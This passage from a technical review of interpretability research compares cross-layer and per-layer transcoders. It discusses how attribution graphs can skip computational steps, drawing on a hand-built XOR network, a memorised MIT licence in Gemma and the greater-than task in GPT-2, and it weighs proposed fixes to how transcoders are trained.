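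Mazur and colleagues also tested whether a graph is a better way to choose features than simpler methods. FLUX tends not to render unusual colours, so "a white stop sign" often comes out red. They suppressed one "red" feature together with three others, and varied only how they chose the three. One annotator judged 240 images for each condition.

| How they chose the three extra features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
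|---|---|---|
| No features suppressed | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest difference from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with "red" | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead over co-activation in producing the requested colour was not statistically significant. Its clearer advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects. The same graph-based set had already worked well on three of the eight prompts. The comparison is valuable because most tests in this section show only that a graph's features have an effect, and here a method that uses only correlations did almost as well. The graph had a larger lead in two other image generators, where a vision-language model judged the images. Among prompts where the unaltered model showed the colour bias, the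 graph-based method fixed 81.9% in FLUX.1 dev and 65.7% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 62.7% and 41.4% for co-activation.

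## Cross-layer transcoders that skip steps the model takes

Because features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to all later layers, a feature in layer 1 can supply part of layer 10's output directly, even if the model computed that part from something in layer 5. The graph would then show one step where the model takes two. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) build a small network in which this happens and argue that the usual training method encourages it.

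### A network with a known intermediate step

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The answer is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they know every step. There are two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

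where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. So e is 1 if a = 1 and b = −1, f is 1 in the reverse case, and g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If both pairs differ, two of the four intermediate values are 1, so i = 2 − 1 = 1. Otherwise at most one of them is 1, so i is 0.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers on all 16 possible inputs using eight features, all in the first layer, that together work as a lookup table. Four of them each activate on one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and write both the intermediate values and the final result. The other four activate when one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but their second-layer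 features take e, f, g and h as input, as the real second layer does.

Ablation shows that the real network needs the step the CLT skips. On the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, both e and h are 1. If we set e to 0 just before the second layer reads it, i becomes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 and the network wrongly answers "false". The CLT's graph has no route from e to i, so it predicts that i will stay at 1. If we set all four intermediate values to 0, the network answers "false" on every input.

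The checks described in section 8 could easily miss this error. The CLT reconstructs everything, so the error nodes are empty and the completeness and replacement scores are both 1. Suppressing the CLT's own features may not reveal the error either. On the input above, only one feature is active, and it writes e, h and i. Removing what it adds to the first layer's output removes e and h, so the real second layer stops producing i, as the graph predicts. The missing step appears only when one changes e by itself.

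### Why training rewards the shortcut

The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use charges each active feature

tanh(c × activation × length of its decoder vectors joined end to end),

where c is a constant and the decoder vectors are what the feature writes to each layer. Ignore the tanh for a moment, and suppose that every activation and every decoder vector has size 1. Two features that each write to one layer cost 1 + 1 = 2. One feature that writes to both layers costs √2, or about 1.41. The second decoder therefore adds only 0.41, while a second feature adds 1. For N layers the comparison is √N against N. The tanh flattens out at high values, which makes extra decoders cheaper still. Some CLTs instead keep a fixed number of the most active features, and for them extra decoders cost nothing.

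The CLT has to activate some first-layer features to reproduce the first layer's output. Reusing those features for the second layer adds less to the sparsity penalty than activating new ones there.

One objection is that a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to do the same job. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, a network like this would need 21 neurons, while the lookup table would need 1,024 entries, one for each true combination. But the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active, not on how many exist, and CLTs for language models have millions of them. The objection is stronger for ordinary text, where the possible combinations vastly outnumber even those features, and Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible there.

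Ameisen and colleagues hoped that making a CLT match the output of every layer, not just the final output, would keep its mechanisms close to the model's. In the Boolean network, the CLT matches every layer's output but still skips a step.

### Amplification or a new step

It makes sense to let features write to many layers, because many models have to amplify the same information repeatedly to keep it usable. Their residual stream vectors grow from layer to layer, and normalisation then makes older information relatively weaker. PLTs represent this amplification with a similar feature in each layer, while a CLT can use a single feature throughout. No step is lost if the later layers only strengthen what is already there. In the Boolean network, by contrast, the second layer reads four values and writes a different one, in a different direction of the residual stream.

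Lange and colleagues propose cutting the connection between the layers to tell the two cases apart. If each layer contributes to the same feature independently, the feature should survive, but if a later layer depends on an intermediate result, its output should disappear. The test is less clear when each layer amplifies a feature using the previous layer's output, because the cut would then weaken the feature too.

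Both patterns may occur in one of Anthropic's own examples, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". Ameisen and colleagues compared the two types of graph on a capital-city analogy, and the average path from input to output had a length of 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. On the Copenhagen prompt, the PLT graph has a path of length 7 made entirely of "Copenhagen" features, which the CLT replaces with features in layer 1. This looks like amplification. The PLT graph also has "Copenhagen" features that activate a "Denmark" feature, after which the two kinds of feature keep reinforcing each other, and the CLT graph does not show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

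They defend the shorter paths because readers have fewer links to interpret and no duplicates to group. A long chain is also fragile, since a single missing feature can prevent readers from tracing the path further back.

Shorter paths can also raise the replacement score, because each step loses some influence to error nodes. If every node gets 80% of its input from tokens and features and 20% from error nodes, a path with two edges retains 64% of the influence and a path with four retains 41%. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors found that CLTs for GPT-2 generally had better replacement scores than PLTs with the same number of parameters, though PLTs were not dramatically worse. The score doesn't distinguish CLT paths that are shorter because duplicates were merged from those that are shorter because steps were skipped.

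Anthropic's perturbation tests do not clearly favour either cross-layer or per-layer transcoders (PLTs). The two types predicted the direction of the real changes about equally well. PLTs had the smaller error one layer after the intervention, but errors then grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs.

### Where the active features are

In language models, the evidence for skipped steps is indirect. If a CLT's early features also cover steps the model takes in later layers, the CLT should have more active features in its early layers than PLTs do. Lange and colleagues trained both types on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, the counts were similar across layers, so the imbalance doesn't seem to come from the model's activations.

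The pattern is less simple in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base with a budget of 360 active features per token, shared freely among 36 layers. The allocation favoured the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. It peaked at 14.4 features in layer 16 and fell to 0.9 in the last layer. But layer 3 got 13.8, although the early layers are easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that early features can write to later layers using little of the budget. They also explain the small number in the last layers this way, since earlier features already supply part of those layers' output. The incentive seems to operate here too, but it doesn't push all the features into the first few layers.

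Attribution in Gemma-2-2B was much more lopsided. Lange and colleagues ran several dozen prompts and added up the positive edges from the features in each layer. With PLTs, the running total rose roughly linearly from the first layer to the last. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. However, this measure assigns everything a feature writes to the layer where the feature begins. A feature that the model merely amplifies would also count as early, so the result can't distinguish amplification from skipped steps. The two transcoders also came from different projects, and differences in their training may have contributed.

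### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The most concrete comparison uses the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorised. Given "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model continues with "sell".

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features together produce this answer. One promotes forms of the word "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar, and memorisation adds a correction.

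The CLT graph also has a "say sell" feature and one that is active at every comma in the list. But both get most of their input directly from features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. This suggests that the model looks up the memorised text and makes little use of grammar. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT to the present-tense features.

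They then tested the PLT's present-tense features, which were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers reversed the features with a factor of −0.7, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention on an invented licence shifted the predictions towards words like "publishing" and "licensing".

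This is good evidence that Gemma has a general signal for verb form and that the signal can affect the memorised text. It is weaker evidence about how much the signal normally contributes to "sell", because reversing a feature is a stronger change than removing it. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT's account could be right, with the PLTs adding structure that the model doesn't use. One commenter thought the CLT might simply have missed a feature here. Lange replies that this is expected, because the sparsity penalty makes CLTs more likely to miss middle-layer features.

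### Per-layer transcoders can take shortcuts too

A PLT graph is not a reliable standard for judging a CLT graph. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained single-layer transcoders on a model that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The transcoder normally learned these two parts for each input. Olah then made one data point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that detected this point and produced all three outputs at once. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three, so it favours this solution, even though the model itself processes the point like any other input.

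Web text contains many copies of the MIT licence, so either type of transcoder could learn to treat it as a special case even if the model did not. This is another reason to be cautious about the CLT's account of the licence.

Olah argues that PLTs nevertheless have limited room to be unfaithful, because each one must match the model's state after a single layer. If two sorting programs must have the same memory contents after every operation, they are probably running the same algorithm. This constraint is weaker for a CLT, because one feature can supply the outputs of several layers without reading what the model computed in between.

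### Goodfire's test on the greater-than task

The mechanism for the greater-than task is partly known in a real model, GPT-2 small. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons in it that lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* checked whether a CLT would find something similar. The researchers drew a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", selected features with strong edges to the most likely answers, and measured each feature's effect on every possible ending for every starting year.

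Many of the features were relevant, but they were less tidy than the neurons:

- The feature with the strongest edge to "18" favours endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it promotes 62 even after 1790.
- Another affects the answer only if the starting year is 1711, and promotes endings close to 11.
- A third is active for starting years below 1727 and promotes small numbers, which works against the task.
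- A fourth promotes even endings after odd starting years. The texts that activate it most strongly include contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons".

Goodfire's researchers compare the narrowest features to special-case lookups. One would expect such features if a CLT replaced a general rule with a table, but there are other explanations. The researchers chose the features using a single prompt, and averaging over many prompts might have removed the odd ones. They also measured each feature's effect in isolation, with a method designed for neurons that write to only one layer. The results also don't show that the CLT skipped a step. The main greater-than features are often in later layers, not at the start of the network, although selecting features by their direct edges to the output probably favours late ones.

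### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

Another commenter on the Boolean network argued that an unfaithful explanation matters only if it makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. A simplified lookup table shows what could happen. Give it four features, one for each true combination. The one for a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1 is

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3),

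and the other three have the same form with different signs. Their sum equals i on all 16 original inputs. Now let a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1. In the real network, e is 2, so i = 2 − 1 = 1. In the table, the largest feature is ReLU(3 + 0 − 3) = 0, so the result is 0. The trained CLT has different weights and would need its own test, but a shortcut that is perfect on familiar inputs can clearly fail on others.

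Lange agrees that a faithful replacement should behave like the model on new data, but thinks faithfulness requires more. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn at school. Their outputs would match on every input, but changing an intermediate result inside each model could show that they use different methods.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that if two mechanisms always give the same outputs in tests, a standard based on outputs must count both as faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. They compare a replacement model to a laboratory animal that biologists study in place of another species. Conclusions carry over only if the two are similar in the relevant way, which researchers seldom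 check.

Šekrst and Geld describe the standard for CLTs as matching outputs. This is too simple, because Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness by how similarly the original model and its replacement respond to perturbations. But Šekrst and Geld also address interventions. They accept the swap from Texas to California as real evidence, because Haiku itself answered "Sacramento" and a bad substitute would tend to predict effects that never appear. However, the swapped features still belong to the transcoder, so they argue that the swap reduces the problem without removing it. The Boolean network is a clear example, because suppressing the CLT's feature has the predicted effect even though the graph omits a step the model takes.

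### Changing how transcoders are trained

Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing the length of each decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to N layers is about N instead of √N, though they had not yet tried this when they proposed it. A commenter who had tried it with CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers. The change also made decoder lengths vary more, which made the penalty harder to tune. The experiment was informal and did not test directly for skipped steps, but the result is not surprising, because the new penalty removes the reduction for extra decoders but still does not penalize the real intermediate step less than the shortcut. If the tanh applies to the total, one feature with two decoders still has a smaller penalty than two features.

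Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would reduce the compute needed for training and prevent the longest jumps, but it would not have helped in the Boolean network, where the skipped step lies between neighbouring layers.

One could also require the same number of active features in every layer. Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT this way, and its average replacement score was 0.577, against 0.617 for the CLT that could divide its active features freely among layers. They did not check whether the constrained CLT skipped fewer steps.

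Olah proposes penalizing the transcoder when its output responds to small input changes differently from the real MLP's output. In the absolute-value model, this penalty removed the feature for the repeated data point. It also seems well suited to the Boolean network, where it would apply to the missing step, because when the answer is true, a small increase in e raises the real second layer's output by the same amount but leaves the CLT's prediction unchanged. Olah tested the idea only on the single-layer model and warns against matching these responses perfectly in language models. Neurons there take part in many features at once, which blurs the responses the transcoder would have to copy.
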